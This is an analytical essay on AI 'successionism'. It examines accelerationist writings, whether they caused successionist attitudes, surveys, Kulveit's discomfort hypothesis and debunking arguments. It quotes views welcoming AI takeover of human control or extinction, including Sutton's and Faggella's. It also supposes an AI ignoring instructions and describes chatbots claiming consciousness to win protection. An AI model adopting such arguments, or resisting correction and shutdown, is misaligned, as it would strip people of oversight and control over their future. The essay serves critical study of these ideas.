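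He also lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names for a "mass demoralization campaign" that he says has lasted six decades. He thinks people who hold such ideas are "captured" by them and suffering from resentment. A reader who believes this can treat a warning as a symptom of that resentment, much as a follower of Land can treat it as the Human Security System defending itself.

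### Whether a denial settles the matter

Andreessen also denies that he is a utopian and that techno-optimism is a political philosophy. Meyer (2023) rejects both denials in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer is plainly right about politics, given how much of the manifesto attacks regulation and central planning. Andreessen's denials are evidence about what the manifesto means, but it can still have implications that he rejects.

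Suppose a company announces that its most capable AI has begun to ignore instructions. A reader who accepts the whole manifesto wouldn't be alarmed, because they believe that people will always be the masters of technology. They also believe that switching the system off would slow AI down, which they consider a form of murder, and that the spiral will continue whatever one company does. This reader has never wished for humanity's replacement and might be horrified by it, but has no remaining reason to act in time to prevent it. These beliefs are enough to make control succession easier to tolerate.

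Andreessen's defenders can answer that this is guilt by association with an imaginary reader. Economists argued against regulation long before anyone thought of AI taking over, and borrowing a phrase does not commit a writer to its inventor's opinions. Astronomers took the term "big bang" from Fred Hoyle, who rejected the theory. The link with e/acc is also weaker evidence than it seems, because *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that both of the movement's founders have repeatedly said they support work to align AI with human welfare. The imaginary reader has also read that the machines work for us, and so should object strongly if a machine stops doing so.

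The defence succeeds for Andreessen's own wishes but less so for his advice, which is safe only if people will always be the masters of technology. He offers no argument that they will. If he is wrong, readers who trusted him will find out late, after learning to distrust everyone who was trying to prepare.

Andreessen's recent statements are consistent with the manifesto. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (2025), Andreessen and Ellis discussed the thermodynamic roots of e/acc, and Andreessen maintained that AI is best understood as code. According to his firm's summary of Andreessen and Rogan's *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), he described AI less as a replacement technology than as a way to augment human thinking. A month later, in Malice and Andreessen's *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (2026), he again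 argued that AI will expand human capability rather than replace it. People at the firm also remain interested in Land. In Dell, Boyle and colleagues' *Monitoring the Situation #3* (2025), three of them discussed him as Silicon Valley's favourite philosopher of the "Dark Enlightenment", another name for neo-reaction, though this does not mean they agree with him.

### "The future of AI is already written"

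The three founders of Mechanize, a company that builds virtual work environments, are much more thorough determinists than Andreessen. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI will take over essentially all human work whether or not anyone wants it to.

The manifestos begin with the history of invention. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and once these exist, several people tend to find the next step at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies with no contact have also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, they already had irrigation,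 street grids, currency and a tax bureaucracy, as Spain did.

Barnett and colleagues then explain the apparent cases of restraint. They argue that countries could limit nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job, and that nobody has cloned a human being because clones would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a large advantage quickly and has no substitute, as with nuclear weapons and strong encryption. In their view, AI that replaces workers would be such a technology, because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there, while a vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room. They conclude that companies and countries that insist on keeping people involved will fall behind.

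The evidence about discovery is good, but what people discover does not determine how they use it. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals but never built carts, probably because they had no large animals to pull them. This fits what Barnett and colleagues say about incentives. Technology does even less to determine who governs. Athens and Sparta had much the same ploughs and spears, yet Athens had an assembly of citizens and Sparta had two hereditary kings.

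Nuclear weapons are a mixed case as well. Nine countries have them, several others could build them but have chosen not to, and South Africa dismantled the six it had made. Barnett and colleagues allow that governments may be able to delay a powerful technology or regulate its use. Control succession depends on how people use AI and what authority they give it, so this concession matters a great deal. Barnett and colleagues compare civilisation to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way, but the stream's route still matters to people in the valley, whose homes it could flood.

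The essay by Barnett and colleagues is about labour, and losing one's job is different from losing control. A shareholder can live off a business without working in it, and for most of history the people who did most of the work had little say in government. But Barnett and colleagues apply their argument to "virtually every job a human can perform", which could include the jobs of judges, generals and prime ministers. If AI did those jobs too, people would lose control unless they kept the power to overrule it. The essay does not discuss whether they could keep that power.

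Barnett and colleagues argue that automation is inevitable and, separately, that it is desirable because it could bring longer lives, an end to chronic pain and a greater capacity for joy. These are all benefits to people, so the essay, like Andreessen's manifesto, doesn't recommend experiential succession. After hearing the founders on a podcast, Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *You Better Mechanize* to "their not minding outcomes I very much mind". The essay's claim that automation is inevitable makes that attitude easier to hold, since there is little point in deciding which outcomes to refuse if the future is already fixed.

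It ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Speeding automation up by even a few years would change who lives through it and how well governments have prepared. An engineer who helped would therefore bear some responsibility for those changes, even if the thought that someone else would do the work anyway might reassure an engineer with doubts.

### Buterin's choice of direction

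A month after Andreessen's manifesto appeared, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded with *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). He agrees with more of the manifesto than most critics do. He points to a chart of life expectancy in which the last century's gains far exceed the losses from its wars and famines, and he considers the cost of even a decade's delay "incredibly high".

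Buterin objects that Andreessen cares about speed and neglects direction. He contrasts three views of technological progress. Opponents of technology see safety behind them and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead. Buterin also sees danger behind, but several paths ahead, some good and some bad. He thinks choosing between them takes "active human intention", because the pursuit of profit alone won't lead to the good ones.

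O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, share this worry about profit, but unlike Buterin they want rich countries to stop pursuing economic growth. They are most concerned about e/acc's "blind faith in markets to guide technological development". The main arguments they attribute to e/acc are all lines from Andreessen's manifesto, so they treat the two as a single ideology. That is fair on markets but would be misleading on human replacement, because the e/acc notes disclaim any loyalty to biology, while Andreessen wants the human population to grow to 50 billion.

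Buterin calls his alternative "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people, for example from pandemics and cyberattacks, so that defence keeps ahead of attack and nobody needs a single powerful authority to keep them safe. He also ran polls asking whether, if a technology were too dangerous for general use, people would rather give one body a monopoly on it or have everyone wait ten years. Large majorities chose to wait, whoever the proposed monopolist was. The respondents follow Buterin online, so the result is weak evidence about the public, but many of them presumably like technology.

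He treats AI as a special case. ForkLog quotes his view that superintelligent AI submitting to humans seems "an incredibly unstable balance", and Fortune (2023) reports his concern that people could end up as pets to machines. He therefore rejects Andreessen's belief that people will always be the masters, so he wants them to act on the risk. One hopeful path he considers is people merging with AI. Torres would count that as another way of replacing the biological species, but someone who merges with a machine to keep some say over the future is not choosing to be replaced by it.

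According to 80,000 Hours, both people who want to speed up AI and their opponents praised the essay. People can evidently be enthusiastic about technology without believing that caution is murder.

### What succession would need in addition

John Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* defines techno-optimism as the view that good outweighs bad in the world, or will do so, largely thanks to technology. A full argument for this view has four premises: a description of the present or future facts, the values by which to judge them, the claim that good prevails by those values, and the claim that technology plays a key part in this. Andreessen cites rising wages and falling prices, judges them by human well-being, and credits technology and markets.

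An advocate of experiential succession would have to change all four. The facts would have to include AI systems that have experiences and a world without people. The values would have to include what is good for those systems and not treat human survival as indispensable. Danaher notes that an optimist may be optimistic about one person, humanity or everything that exists, and he allows for optimists who expect posthuman descendants. Andreessen is an optimist about humanity, and his reasons don't support a world without people.

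The third premise would need the most argument. A world of contented AI systems and no people, in which the good far outweighs the bad, would satisfy Danaher's definition. It may also satisfy the rival definition that Königs discusses in a reply to him, on which techno-optimists need only think that technology makes the world better. But a world with both people and the same AI systems might be better still. A successionist who thinks replacement is desirable has to show that such a world is impossible or that people would not make it better. Finally, technology would have to do its good by replacing the people it was supposed to help.

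The case for control succession requires less, because its advocates can keep human well-being as the measure. They have to add that AI would look after it better than people do, and that governing themselves matters less to people than the results. Andreessen would have trouble accepting the second claim, since he writes that he believes in agency and in "liberating people to make their own choices".

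Danaher (2020) argues in *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence* that there are two reasons to embrace widespread human obsolescence. But someone can be obsolete at work and still have a good life and a vote, like a retired carpenter whose old workshop now runs on robots.

Danaher also observes that techno-optimists may be inclined towards determinism, because human choices are an unreliable basis for confidence. Kevin Kelly, whom Andreessen lists as a patron saint of techno-optimism, describes the sum of all technology as a superorganism with its own momentum. Danaher thinks the strongest forms of techno-optimism, which hold that technology guarantees a good future, are indefensible because nobody can predict technology that far ahead. He defends a modest form, in which people can together choose worthwhile goals and build institutions that select the right technologies, and are more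 likely to succeed if they believe they can. This optimism is based on what people will do with their control over technology, so if they handed that control to AI, they would need a new reason for optimism, based on what the AI would do.

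## Whether these writings caused successionist attitudes

Land, Verdon and Andreessen all wrote things that could make human replacement easier to accept, but this does not show that many people accept it because they read them. Some writers are more confident about this influence than their evidence justifies. O'Neill and colleagues state that AI development "is being influenced by the ideology of accelerationism", but they support this mainly by describing what accelerationists believe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that ideas about AI succeeding humanity have "gradually gained momentum", but it cites Sigal Samuel, the journalist who wrote the Vox article about the New York symposium, so the paper and the article count as only one source for the claim.

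The best evidence would be a successionist's own account of which text changed their mind, ideally with some record of what they thought before. Distinctive borrowings would also be strong evidence. Scholars of ancient manuscripts work out which scribe copied from which by looking for shared mistakes, because two scribes rarely make the same odd error independently. The claim that Jeremy England's physics favours ever greater intelligence could be used in the same way. England's papers don't support it, so anyone who repeats it probably got it from e/acc, directly or at second hand.

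Going to a party or a conference is weaker evidence because it shows only interest. Dates can't establish that a text caused an attitude, though they can rule it out. Surveys that ask about both reading and attitudes could show whether readers of these texts are more likely than other people to accept replacement.

### Stated debts and shared phrases

The writers most clearly influenced one another. Andreessen credits Land for a phrase and recommends the founders of e/acc by name. Vox points to Garry Tan, head of the startup investor Y Combinator, who put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Another example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told Verdon in a post, "you cannot outaccelerate me". Vox then refers to "tech heavyweights who've embraced successionism".

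These examples don't support that description. In his post, Altman boasted about speed. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Tan has denied that e/acc means replacing humans with robots and wrote that it stands for more humans, more prosperity and more AIs.

People who followed e/acc could have picked up either pro-human or successionist views from it. One issue of the movement's newsletter answers "No" to the question of whether e/acc wants to get rid of humans, and adds, "We are humans, and we love humans." Another issue describes the ideology as not "human-centric". In December 2022 someone asked Verdon whether the consciousness he hoped to preserve could be something other than human, and he replied, "Yes. Correct". Truthdig suspects that the friendlier statements are marketing. Even if so, a follower who saw only those statements would have thought e/acc was pro-human.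 The number of people who use the e/acc label is therefore a poor guide to the number of successionists.

Shared phrases are even less reliable evidence of borrowing. Verdon wants to preserve the "light of consciousness", and Faggella talks about the flame of consciousness. But before e/acc existed, Musk was already using "the light of consciousness" to argue for settling Mars, and he doesn't want AI to take over. The argument from England's physics would be much better evidence, but of the successionists Vox and Truthdig quote, only Verdon uses it.

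### A symposium and a reception

The organisers of the September 2025 symposium invited Samuel on the condition that the article name only the keynote speakers, so readers can't find out how most of the others came to their views. People from AI companies and policy think tanks attended, which shows that the idea is reaching people with some influence over AI. Their attendance doesn't show that they or their employers agree with it, since Carson also attended and argued the opposite. The event was by invitation, so opinion there doesn't indicate opinion elsewhere. Faggella himself guessed that it was the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson, which suggests that the successionist view is rare.

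The reasons people gave are more informative than their presence. The company researcher who was content for humans to die out took comfort in what AI had inherited from human writing. That reason has little to do with Land, who expected nothing human to survive, or with the e/acc notes, whose argument is based on energy. The biologist who wanted AI to direct its own evolution sounds closer to Verdon, but a biologist would already know about evolution without e/acc. Vox itself begins the history of successionism with Larry Page in 2015 and credits e/acc only with amplifying it.

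Land's following is easier to see. VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* describes admirers surrounding him in a packed room at a private reception to welcome him to San Francisco. The invitation called the event a "Nick Land Acknowledgement". Wolf Tivy, the founder of Palladium, hosted it in a mansion that reportedly belonged to David Holz, the head of the image-generation company Midjourney. The guests included the musician Grimes, the podcaster Justin Murphy, and Max Novendstern, who founded the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin with Altman. Curtis Yarvin, a neo-reactionary writer who wants to replace democracy with rule by a chief executive, made a surprise appearance.

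He took questions for about an hour, on subjects including Gnostic Calvinism, simulation theory and the inevitability of death. Yarvin then joined him, and they discussed whether society always drifts to the left and what had become of the Dark Enlightenment. Land said it would be "absolutely fantastic" to see the world break up into tiny states. By then, people in the audience were looking at their phones. Murphy complained afterwards that Land and Yarvin were too negative, considering how well things were going: "We've got AI! We've got crypto! We've got power!"

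VICE's reporter writes that Land's ideas have begun to influence the policies of "the most powerful people on Earth", but doesn't name a policy. The party shows that Land has admirers with money and connections, but not that they want machines to replace them, since someone could easily have come for Yarvin's politics or to meet Grimes. The reporter had been reading Land for years and found the work haunting, but was plainly not a convert.

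Tivy's magazine, Palladium, is another example of interest without agreement. Its essay on Land says that "extinctionist accelerationists seem insane" but that nobody has properly answered them. The essay is probably the clearest record of Land's arguments affecting someone's views on human replacement, and those arguments led the writer to look for a way to avoid replacement.

### Successionists before e/acc

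In 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a famous novelist, told a newspaper that people were "creating our own successors" in their machines. He recommended destroying every machine. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the prospect of such successors in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He has described future machines as humanity's offspring, "ourselves in more potent form". In a 1989 article quoted by Truthdig, Moravec predicted that machines would soon manage their own design and construction and would no longer need "the society of flesh and blood humans". He thought genes had "finally outsmarted themselves" after four billion years of competing with one another.

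Moravec presented succession as inevitable, natural and good before Land wrote "Machinic Desire" in 1993, so he can't have got the idea from Land's texts about AI. If either influenced the other, Moravec influenced Land.

Page's remark to Musk also came too early for e/acc to have caused it. A press report in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) places it at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, where Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms. Musk repeated the story in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026) reports that he told the jury OpenAI exists because of that insult. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told". Musk has an interest in telling it, because it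 presents him as humanity's defender.

But the physicist Max Tegmark also described Page's argument in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, seven years before Musk sued. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Tegmark recalled Page arguing at the party that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. In a Wall Street Journal essay, David Price calls people with such views "Cheerful Apocalyptics". The extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* date Page's argument to 2017, apparently because the book's date was mistaken for the conversation's. Both the conversation and the book came years before e/acc.

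Page could have read Land, whose collected writings came out in 2011, but none of these accounts suggests that he had. His vocabulary suggests a different influence. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970 to criticise the way people treat animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous. Page extended this well-known moral complaint to digital minds, which requires no theory of markets or thermodynamics. Also in 2015, the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church called Way of the Future, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes as devoted to a "Godhead" based on AI. There is no documented influence from Land in this case either.

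Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, compares AI systems to children. He asked Price whether parents would want a button that turned their child off if it did the wrong thing. Price then asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AI systems deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that there is nothing sacred about human DNA, and that if people were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK".

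The comparison explains why complete control over a conscious being might be wrong, but it only weakly supports succession. Parents don't want an off switch for their children, but they do grab a toddler who runs towards a road, and the police arrest grown children who attack people. Parents also expect their children to outlive them because everyone dies eventually, which is very different from agreeing to let the children kill them. And most people who want their children to inherit the world mean human children.

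The documented influence on Sutton is Moravec. Sutton's slides on the Future of Life Institute's website reproduce two figures that he credits to Moravec in 1998. The figures show the growth of computing power, so they document a source for his forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, but not for his values.

In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) described AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". He also urged people to avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety", a phrase that resembles Verdon's writing. But people distrusted central power long before e/acc existed, and Sutton draws the lesson from human politics. Nobody has documented that Land or Verdon influenced him.

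Going by the dates, Faggella is the only one of these writers whom e/acc could have influenced, since *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2023 text of his. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* quotes his definition of a worthy successor as "a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable" that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, control the government and determine the future of life. This definition covers control succession even if humans survive. Unlike Land, Faggella requires the successor to have moral value, so an AI that beat everyone else but had none would not be worthy. He shares an audience with e/acc and may have learned from it, but none of these accounts documents that he did.

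Other successionists seem to have reached the conclusion by different routes. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another prominent AI researcher, finds grandeur in being a small part of a scheme that leads the universe "from lower complexity towards higher complexity". In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that people should engineer their own extinction if the planet's resources could then support artificial creatures with better lives. His argument is about welfare and does not depend on any claim about capitalism.

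### Changing what is respectable

Accelerationist writing could also matter without converting anyone. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has spoken off the record with researchers at the leading AI companies, told Qureshi in a June 2026 interview that accelerationists had turned "doomer" into something close to a slur for people who want to slow down or regulate AI. Founders now gain status from slogans about automating all human labour. Sun thinks that this steers impressionable young people away from safety work, and that the insult has been very effective in Washington.

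If Sun is right, e/acc has made it more embarrassing to object to succession. People who privately dread it may keep quiet, and a small group of successionists may therefore meet less resistance. She also notes that technical safety work is less stigmatized, partly because respected pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI. Her account is one journalist's impression, but she talked to the people concerned, and it fits the evidence better than mass conversion to successionism does.

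Sun also met a few people she calls "successionist-lite", who don't care whether humans stay in control or would prefer that they didn't. One of them, at a conference workshop, was less worried about what would happen to humans than that "the monkeys", meaning people, might be "still running the show". Another told her he was much more interested in what AI systems would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun attributes such views to a belief that a more intelligent species deserves more, or to finding AI the more interesting subject. The belief about intelligence resembles what Verdon now says, but Sun doesn't trace it to him, and people have for centuries used the same reasoning to justify ruling over animals.

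### Discomfort as the demand

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, proposes a different kind of cause in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an October 2025 essay. He thinks successionism spreads because it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. He draws on a theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. On this view, when two of a person's models of the world predict different things, the conflict is also a kind of error, and an idea that removes it is attractive whether or not it is true.

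He describes five sources of discomfort around AI:

- People who build AI usually know the basic argument that it could escape human control, but they also want to be the heroes of their own lives.
- It is sad to think that AI may make human skill and achievement irrelevant.
- The prospect of a future without anything of value is frightening to think about.
- People want to be on the winning side of history.
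- Centuries of experience suggest that technology makes life better, which clashes with warnings about AI.

Kulveit expects these pressures to grow as very powerful AI gets closer, and to be strongest among people socially close to those building it. Successionism relieves all five at once. It lets builders see themselves as heroes on the winning side, and see the future as good even though humans are not in it.

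Most of the ideas that provide this relief already existed, and Kulveit sorts them into four groups. The first makes the loss of humanity seem less bad, as in Faggella's remark that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. The second raises the standing of the AI that would take over. Kulveit includes Moravec, Sutton and the campaign against speciesism in this group, along with the e/acc notes, which he uses to illustrate how impressive-sounding arguments can exploit people's confusion about what is valuable. The third consists of claims that the outcome is inevitable, which make defeat look like destiny. His example is the essay by the founders of Mechanize. The fourth celebrates power and struggle, which he illustrates with Andreessen's adaptation of Marinetti.

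Kulveit compares cultural change to a search in which many people recombine old ideas, and the combinations that spread are those that relieve the most discomfort. Ideology supplies the ideas, and discomfort creates the demand for them. The list includes Andreessen but not Land. Andreessen's inclusion is less surprising on this account, because a reader can adopt his enthusiasm for conquest without his belief that humans will always be in charge.

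If Kulveit is right, e/acc matters less than its critics suppose. He writes that some ideology will emerge to fill the gap, and that the question is which one. Without Verdon, uncomfortable researchers could still have turned to Moravec's idea of "mind children" and the word "speciesism".

But discomfort doesn't explain why anyone chooses successionism in particular. Kulveit acknowledges that builders can also feel better by telling themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first, and he considers these beliefs more common than successionism. A persuasive piece of writing could lead a few people to the rarer option, but so could a friend or a tendency to find people tiresome.

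Kulveit also identifies chatbots as a source of successionist ideas that didn't exist when Moravec was writing. Chatbots can repeat and spread ideas, and those that claim to be conscious or form close bonds with users may win more attention and protection. AI companies counteract this because they want products that seem harmless. Kulveit considers the overall effect unclear, but it could eventually exceed the influence of Verdon's posts, since far more people talk to chatbots than read manifestos.

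### Reasons, moods and money

Among the readers who objected in the discussion below the essay, one doubted that relief from discomfort is the main reason people adopt successionism, and argued that many reach it by reasoning about value, consciousness and the long-term future. The reader added that explaining beliefs by discomfort could undermine nearly every belief if the explanation ignores the possibility that people used a reliable method.

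Kulveit replied that he does not think most ideas spread this way. People stop at red lights because the rule is useful. But successionism doesn't help anyone predict events or coordinate with others, so its spread needs another explanation. He also doubts that good reasoning explains it. Questions about ultimate value are so hard that a clever person can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any answer, and tends to find them for what they already want to believe. He added that "close to zero philosophers" endorse the forms of successionism he discusses, and that people who reason carefully about the future usually end up with some mixture of transhumanism and uncertainty.

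At least one philosopher, Shiller, has defended replacement, though few have. The weakness in the reply is that bad reasoning can also persuade people. Someone might read the e/acc notes, miss the change from entropy to utility, and accept the conclusion without feeling any distress. The text would then be a cause in its own right, and the person might give up the conclusion once somebody pointed out the mistake.

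Another reader thought Kulveit was projecting his own feelings onto successionists. In this reader's view, most of them never felt the fear or sadness he describes, because they assume progress is good and have never seriously considered the downside. The evidence is mixed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind the basic AI drives, so most could not have been uneasy about that argument. But 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so general unease could still be widespread.

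Sun's interviews also suggest that unease is common. She asked researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and nearly all had no idea. Many said it was a scary time. Yet she found successionist views only in a small group. If most researchers are uneasy and few are successionists, unease alone can't be enough to produce successionist views.

A reader who defended building powerful AI pointed out that he did not work in the field and so lacked the temptations Kulveit describes. He argued that humans will probably destroy themselves with or without AI, and that an AI could at least preserve itself, so some intelligence would survive. Although he has no AI career to justify, the argument offers consolation to anyone who dreads a universe without minds. Another participant had already made a similar point, that builders' guilt is only one of the five sources of discomfort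 and the others affect many more people.

That reply shows how easily the hypothesis can be made to fit any evidence. Moravec and the researcher on the hotel balcony were both cheerful. Kulveit could say that successionism had relieved the pressure on them, but if they had been miserable, he could have said that they were still under pressure. One reader complained that people have always dismissed their opponents' beliefs as convenient, and that scientific-sounding words give this explanation authority without any test that might prove it wrong. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety.

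People who are uncomfortable about AI replacing humans can also respond in more obvious ways than by becoming successionists. A reader compared AI takeover to death, which people tend to handle by accepting it, by not thinking about it, or by deciding that it gives life meaning. Successionism resembles deciding that death is good, but the reader expected acceptance to be more common. Dean Ball described a similar attitude in the AI industry, where people consider human replacement inevitable without thinking it good. People who build AI can also focus on their salaries, and those with valuable shares in an AI company have a reason to like any argument against slowing down, however they feel about becoming obsolete.

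### What surveys have asked

Estimates of how many people in AI hold successionist views vary widely. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier told Price that such sentiments came up regularly when AI researchers talked at dinners and parties. He thought the believers were few but held positions of great influence. Truthdig quotes an academic paper that calls the sentiment "alarmingly common" among leading researchers. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten puts the share of AI developers who would accept replacement at 5 to 10% but gives no source.

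The large surveys do not measure successionist attitudes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, each of whom received one of three similar questions. One was how likely future advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. The average is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

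A researcher who answered 50% might be campaigning for a ban or looking forward to the outcome. The question also combines extinction and disempowerment, so it can't separate experiential succession from control succession. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5% to a version of the question from an audience at Harvard before the event. That is about three times the researchers' average, but it doesn't show that the audience was three times as keen on extinction.

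Surveys of the public have the same limitation, since their results are also forecasts. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that 47.9% of a US sample in 2023 agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", while 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. These figures total 105.1%, so at least 5% agreed with both statements if the same people answered both questions. They may have expected humans to misuse an AI that obeyed them, or they may not have thought about it for long. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports the result of an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 US adults for Yahoo.

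Questions about worry come closer to measuring approval, since people rarely worry about things they want. Truthdig cites a survey in which 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. But the other 45% were not all successionists, because people who thought the danger was remote also had little reason to worry.

None of these surveys asked whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, or whether respondents had read Land, the e/acc notes or Andreessen. No survey appears to link successionist attitudes to any of the three.

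### How to find out

A useful survey would have to distinguish what people expect from what they want, and separate AI control from human extinction. Researchers could ask people how likely AI systems are to one day make the most important decisions, and then whether that would be good if humans lived comfortably. They could ask separately whether it would be good if humans died out and conscious AI systems led good lives in their place. Respondents would also report what they had read, when they read it, and what work they do.

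People may not answer honestly, since the guests at the symposium knew that their view was taboo. To address this, social scientists show half of the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.00 and 2.07, about 7% of people agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has had to admit it. The method needs very large samples because answers to the harmless statements vary widely.

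A survey at a single point in time still couldn't show whether e/acc causes successionist views, because people who already like the idea of succession may seek out e/acc. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a passage from the e/acc notes, others a passage from Andreessen and others an article about gardening, then comparing their views on replacement a few weeks later. They would need about 1,060 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 8%. Recruiting that many people would be easy among the public but nearly impossible among the staff of AI companies.

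The same experiment could test Kulveit's account if researchers first asked half of the participants to write about how AI might make their own work pointless. If discomfort makes people want successionist ideas, the e/acc passage should persuade these participants more than the others. Researchers could also follow computer science graduates from before their first job and compare those who join AI companies with those who join banks. On Kulveit's account, the graduates at AI companies should first become uneasy, and those who then turn to successionism should feel better afterwards. If they were already successionists before they applied, the job did not cause their views.

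Researchers could also test whether people came to support experiential succession through reasoning. Arguments for it depend on the AI systems being conscious, so a survey could describe a brilliant successor that felt nothing and ask respondents whether they would still support succession. People persuaded by the argument would withdraw their support, while those who mainly wanted to feel better about their work would have a motive to keep it.

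## When the origin of a belief counts against it

Suppose those studies found that the e/acc notes had turned hundreds of engineers into successionists. Whether this would count against successionism, as critics would probably claim, depends on how the notes changed the engineers' minds, because only some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a claim is false merely because of where it came from. According to *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (Srinivasan, 2019), the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term in 1934. In a 1938 book, Hans Reichenbach distinguished how someone arrived at a theory from whether it was justified. He seems to have had a personal reason to insist on this distinction. The Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own, and he wrote the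 book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin.

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) gives a less serious example, the suggestion that Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, a critic would still have to find something wrong with the reasons Marx gave.

But the cause of a belief is sometimes relevant. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory both causes the belief and is a good reason for it. If he had tossed a coin instead, the belief would have had a cause but no reason. Kahane thinks that people who learn that one of their beliefs came from a coin toss should give it up, even though it may happen to be true.

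### The debunking schema

A debunking argument applies this thought to less obvious cases. Kahane gives it two premises and a conclusion:

1. Causal premise: process X explains why a person believes a claim.
2. Epistemic premise: X does not track the truth.
3. Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

Roughly, a process tracks the truth if it tends to make people believe a claim when the claim is true and not when it is false. For example, looking out of the window tracks whether it is raining, while wishful thinking does not.

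The conclusion is only about whether the believer has good reason for the belief. The coin toss doesn't show that Tom's baby is a girl, and debunking the belief that succession is good wouldn't show that succession is bad. Both sides of a dispute might even hold their views for reasons unrelated to whether those views are true.

The causal premise must claim more than that X contributed to the belief, because every belief has some irrelevant causes. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but this is no objection to relativity. Kahane therefore requires that X leave no role for any cause that does track the truth. A person's reasons for a belief can also change. Someone who became a successionist to annoy his parents may have found good arguments since, and may now hold the view because of them. The debunking argument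 would then fail, unless the wish to annoy his parents also made those arguments look good to him.

Finally, a person whose belief is unjustified might still find another justification for it. Kahane thinks this helps less in ethics than elsewhere, because people eventually run out of reasons. If someone asks why pain is bad, most people can only say that it seems bad. An argument that debunked this impression would leave the belief without support.

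### How far an assertion should move someone

The difference between debunking a belief and refuting it is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, then hears that a certain group asserts it. Imagine 100 claims with the same 20% chance, 20 of them true and 80 false.

If the group would assert 60% of the claims whether or not they were true, it would assert 12 true ones and 48 false ones. Since 20% of those 60 assertions are true, the listener has learned nothing and should still give each claim a 20% chance of being true.

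If the group would assert 60% of the true claims but only 20% of the false ones, it would assert 12 true claims and 16 false ones. Now 12 of 28 assertions are true, and the listener should move to about 43%. The general rule is:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the assertion if true / chance of the assertion if false)

Here the odds that the claim is true start at 1 to 4. The group is three times as likely to assert the claim if it is true as if it is false, so the odds become 3 to 4 after the group asserts it, a probability of 3 in 7.

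A successful debunking argument shows that the ratio on the right is 1. A listener who had raised their estimate to 43% should then return to 20%, not to zero. To push the estimate below 20%, a critic would have to show that the group asserts claims of this kind more often when they are false. If it did so three times as often, the estimate would fall from 20% to about 8%. It is much easier to show that people would have said something whether or not it was true than to show that they are reliably wrong.

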